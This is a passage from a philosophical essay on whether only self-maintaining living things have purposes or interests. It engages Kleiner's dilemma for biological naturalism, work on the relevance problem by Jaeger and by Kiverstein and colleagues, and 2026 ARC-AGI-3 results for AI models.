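- They could say that only living things count. Without a reason why being alive matters, this only repeats the verdict that it is supposed to justify.
- They could require a thing to respond to damage and keep itself in order. But a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates infected files.
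- They could exclude things whose ends come from somebody's intentions. But where an end came from is one question and whose end it is now is another.

They accept that a wheelbarrow has a good of its own. This is less radical than it sounds, because for them having such a good only makes a thing a candidate for moral concern. They leave open whether anyone should care about the wheelbarrow's good.

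Many readers will take the wheelbarrow as proof that the argument went wrong somewhere. The life-based criterion has an advantage here, because if interests come from self-maintenance, the maple and the synthetic cell have them and the wheelbarrow doesn't. A defender can also answer the complaint that she is only repeating the verdict. She can use closure of constraints to explain what the maple does that the wheelbarrow doesn't, without using the word "alive". But if interests come from self-maintenance, it would be in the male spider's interest to stay in his den, whereas on Basl and Sandler's account he should go out and look for a mate.

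No experiment on spiders could decide between these answers. If both sides also give up the word "interest", one says that going out helps the spider do what his ancestors were selected for, and the other says that staying in helps him last longer. Both statements are true. That leaves the moral question of whether either fact gives anyone a reason to do something for the spider. Peter Singer, who thinks that only beings that can feel have interests, would say that neither does by itself, and the biology of self-maintenance doesn't settle whether he is right.

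### Saying in advance what would count

Anyone who claims to have discovered that only living things have purposes of their own should be able to say beforehand what would count as finding such a purpose in a machine. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, makes a similar demand of Seth's view that only living things are conscious. He thinks many of the features of life that Seth mentions are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use ideas about prediction and free energy to design AI systems, and they are building chips in which the exact timing of signals matters.

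Kleiner concludes that the view faces a dilemma. If its supporters name a definite property, such as self-maintenance, someone may soon build a machine that has it. If they name whatever machines currently lack, their criterion only tracks the limits of existing technology, and they will have to change it each time machines overcome one.

Kleiner wants a definition that avoids both problems and doesn't rely on an undefined notion of life. His proposal builds on a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam, who held that being able to feel pain is having a certain kind of organisation, which a mathematical description could capture. Kleiner defines biological naturalism as the denial that any such description exists, whatever mathematics it uses. On this view, if engineers can build only what they can describe, no design of theirs will make anything conscious.

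This definition, applied to purpose, separates theorists who seem to agree. Montévil and Mossio's closure of constraints would describe every system with purposes, and it could be written out as a network of dependencies. A theorist who relies on it is therefore not a biological naturalist about purpose in Kleiner's sense. She can accept the part of his dilemma about definite properties, because she claims only that nobody has built a system that fits the description, which leaves open whether someone could.

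Jaeger treats the criterion as a discovery. With Walsh, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and others, he argued in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024) that all organisms pick out what is relevant to them, and that this ability can't be fully formalised. This is one of the few cases where a life-based theory seems to have consequences for what machines can do.

### A prediction about relevance

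A woman cooking dinner knows thousands of things, including the capital of Peru and the date of her next dental appointment. When the smoke alarm goes off, she ignores nearly all of them without first having to consider and reject each one. Since the early days of AI, researchers have struggled to give machines this ability. Anything a machine knows might be relevant to what it should do next, and if it has to check everything, it will never act. Philosophers call this the relevance problem, and it is closely related to the frame problem.

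Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, think that organisms avoid this problem because they have needs. A hungry animal's needs already shape what it perceives, so it doesn't have to work out which parts of a neutral scene bear on food. They write that this sensitivity to context has so far "proven difficult to engineer" in artificial agents. They blame the usual method, in which a system learns an internal model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, because nobody had managed to specify relevance within such a model.

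Kiverstein and colleagues predict that an agent with nothing of its own to sustain will have trouble telling what is relevant, but they don't say that a machine could never do this or would have to be alive to do it. They accept that it is hard to build something that physically produces itself, and recommend building robots with self-sustaining habits instead. Things around such a robot would matter to it according to whether they helped sustain those habits. They suggest that Friston's free energy principle might supply the mathematics, though they note that the principle also applies to swinging pendulums, which have no stake in anything.

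Jaeger and colleagues made a stronger claim. They argued that an organism has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before it can apply any rule. They think every organism does this, even a bacterium, because of the way it produces and maintains itself. An algorithm can only begin once somebody has defined the problem, so on their view no algorithm could completely capture how organisms define problems, however fast the computer or large the model.

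### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes fairly close to checking the weaker claim. It consists of small, unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of the games.

At first the results seemed to support Kiverstein and colleagues. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April, gave 0.50% as the best score for any leading AI model. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's models alike. On the same day it scored 99.9% in different software, which used features that OpenAI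 had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The 62.7% is the fairer score to compare with those of the earlier models.

Either figure counts against the view that a system with nothing of its own to sustain can't tell what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation, because GPT-6 Astra has nothing of its own to sustain by playing. Defenders of the view can reply that OpenAI's engineers helped decide what was relevant in the run that scored 99.9%, since choosing what to keep from a long record partly means judging relevance. But the engineers didn't tell the model which objects mattered in each game, and the model had already scored well above 50% with the standard software.

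The result is less relevant to the claim by Jaeger and colleagues, because a game belongs to what Jaeger calls a small world, however puzzling it is at first. It has fixed rules, a few possible moves and a way of winning that its designer chose. In what he calls a large world, nobody has decided beforehand what counts as winning.

Other tests from 2026 were closer to the large world, and AI agents did worse in them. The OpenLife agents struggled to find the problems they needed to solve, and none of the models in Hong's test met the standard for an employee. These failures fit the prediction but support it only weakly. Most people would also struggle to live on a book of essays sold to strangers online, and nobody gave human volunteers the same start as the OpenLife agents. Hong's result doesn't show whether the models missed what was important or made ordinary mistakes.

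Masumori and Ikegami's 2025 simulation suggests the opposite. Their agents usually treated the poison as relevant, although their orders gave them no reason to.

A fairer test would compare two agents with the same training and tools, only one of which had the kind of self-sustaining habits that Kiverstein and colleagues describe. If that agent coped better in situations new to both, that would be evidence for their proposal. But it would be evidence about habits, which a robot can have without being alive.

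### If no result could count against it

Defenders of the criterion must now either tie it to what systems are able to do, as Kiverstein and colleagues partly did, or say that it was never about abilities. If they tie it to abilities, it makes predictions, and a machine that does what the criterion rules out counts against it. They can save the criterion by switching to an ability that machines still lack, but this is the gap-filling that Kleiner warned about, and machines may not lack that ability for long, given that ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months. If the criterion was never about abilities, no test score can refute it, but its defenders need another reason why it matters whether a system produces itself.

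Most defenders of the criterion will say that it was never about abilities, and they have a good argument. Suppose a man hires a private detective to find out whether his wife is seeing someone. From a hundred details in a hotel lobby, the detective picks out the two that bear on the case, but she has no stake in his marriage. Being able to tell what is relevant to a task is therefore different from having a stake in it. On this view, GPT-6 Astra can likewise tell what is relevant to the game without having a stake in it. Unlike the detective, it also has no life of its own in which things matter.

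The detective example shows that Kiverstein and colleagues conflate two problems. They describe the problem of meaning as how to build an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals, and then equate it with the problem of relevance. If the two were the same, a machine that dealt well with relevance would have gone a long way towards having values of its own. If they are separate, as the example suggests, the machine's success doesn't show that it is any closer to having such values, and organisms' needs aren't the only possible solution to the relevance problem.

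The other reason the life-based reply gives for caring about self-production is that nothing can go well or badly for a system without it. On this view, a bacterium is worse off when it fails to reach sugar, but nothing is worse off when the agent loses a game. This would be a good reason to care about the distinction if it were true, but it assumes that things can be good or bad for a system that merely keeps itself going, which is as disputed as the criterion itself. Someone who agrees with Singer will say that the bacterium isn't worse off in any way that matters either, and that the line should be drawn between things that feel and things that don't.

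The reply also has a consequence that its defenders don't always accept. If a machine's success at a test is no evidence that it has purposes, its failure is no evidence that it lacks them, so defenders who give this reply can't cite the mistakes of AI agents in their favour. Yet Jaeger, and Soto and Sonnenschein, write about what AI will never achieve as well as about whose goals it has.
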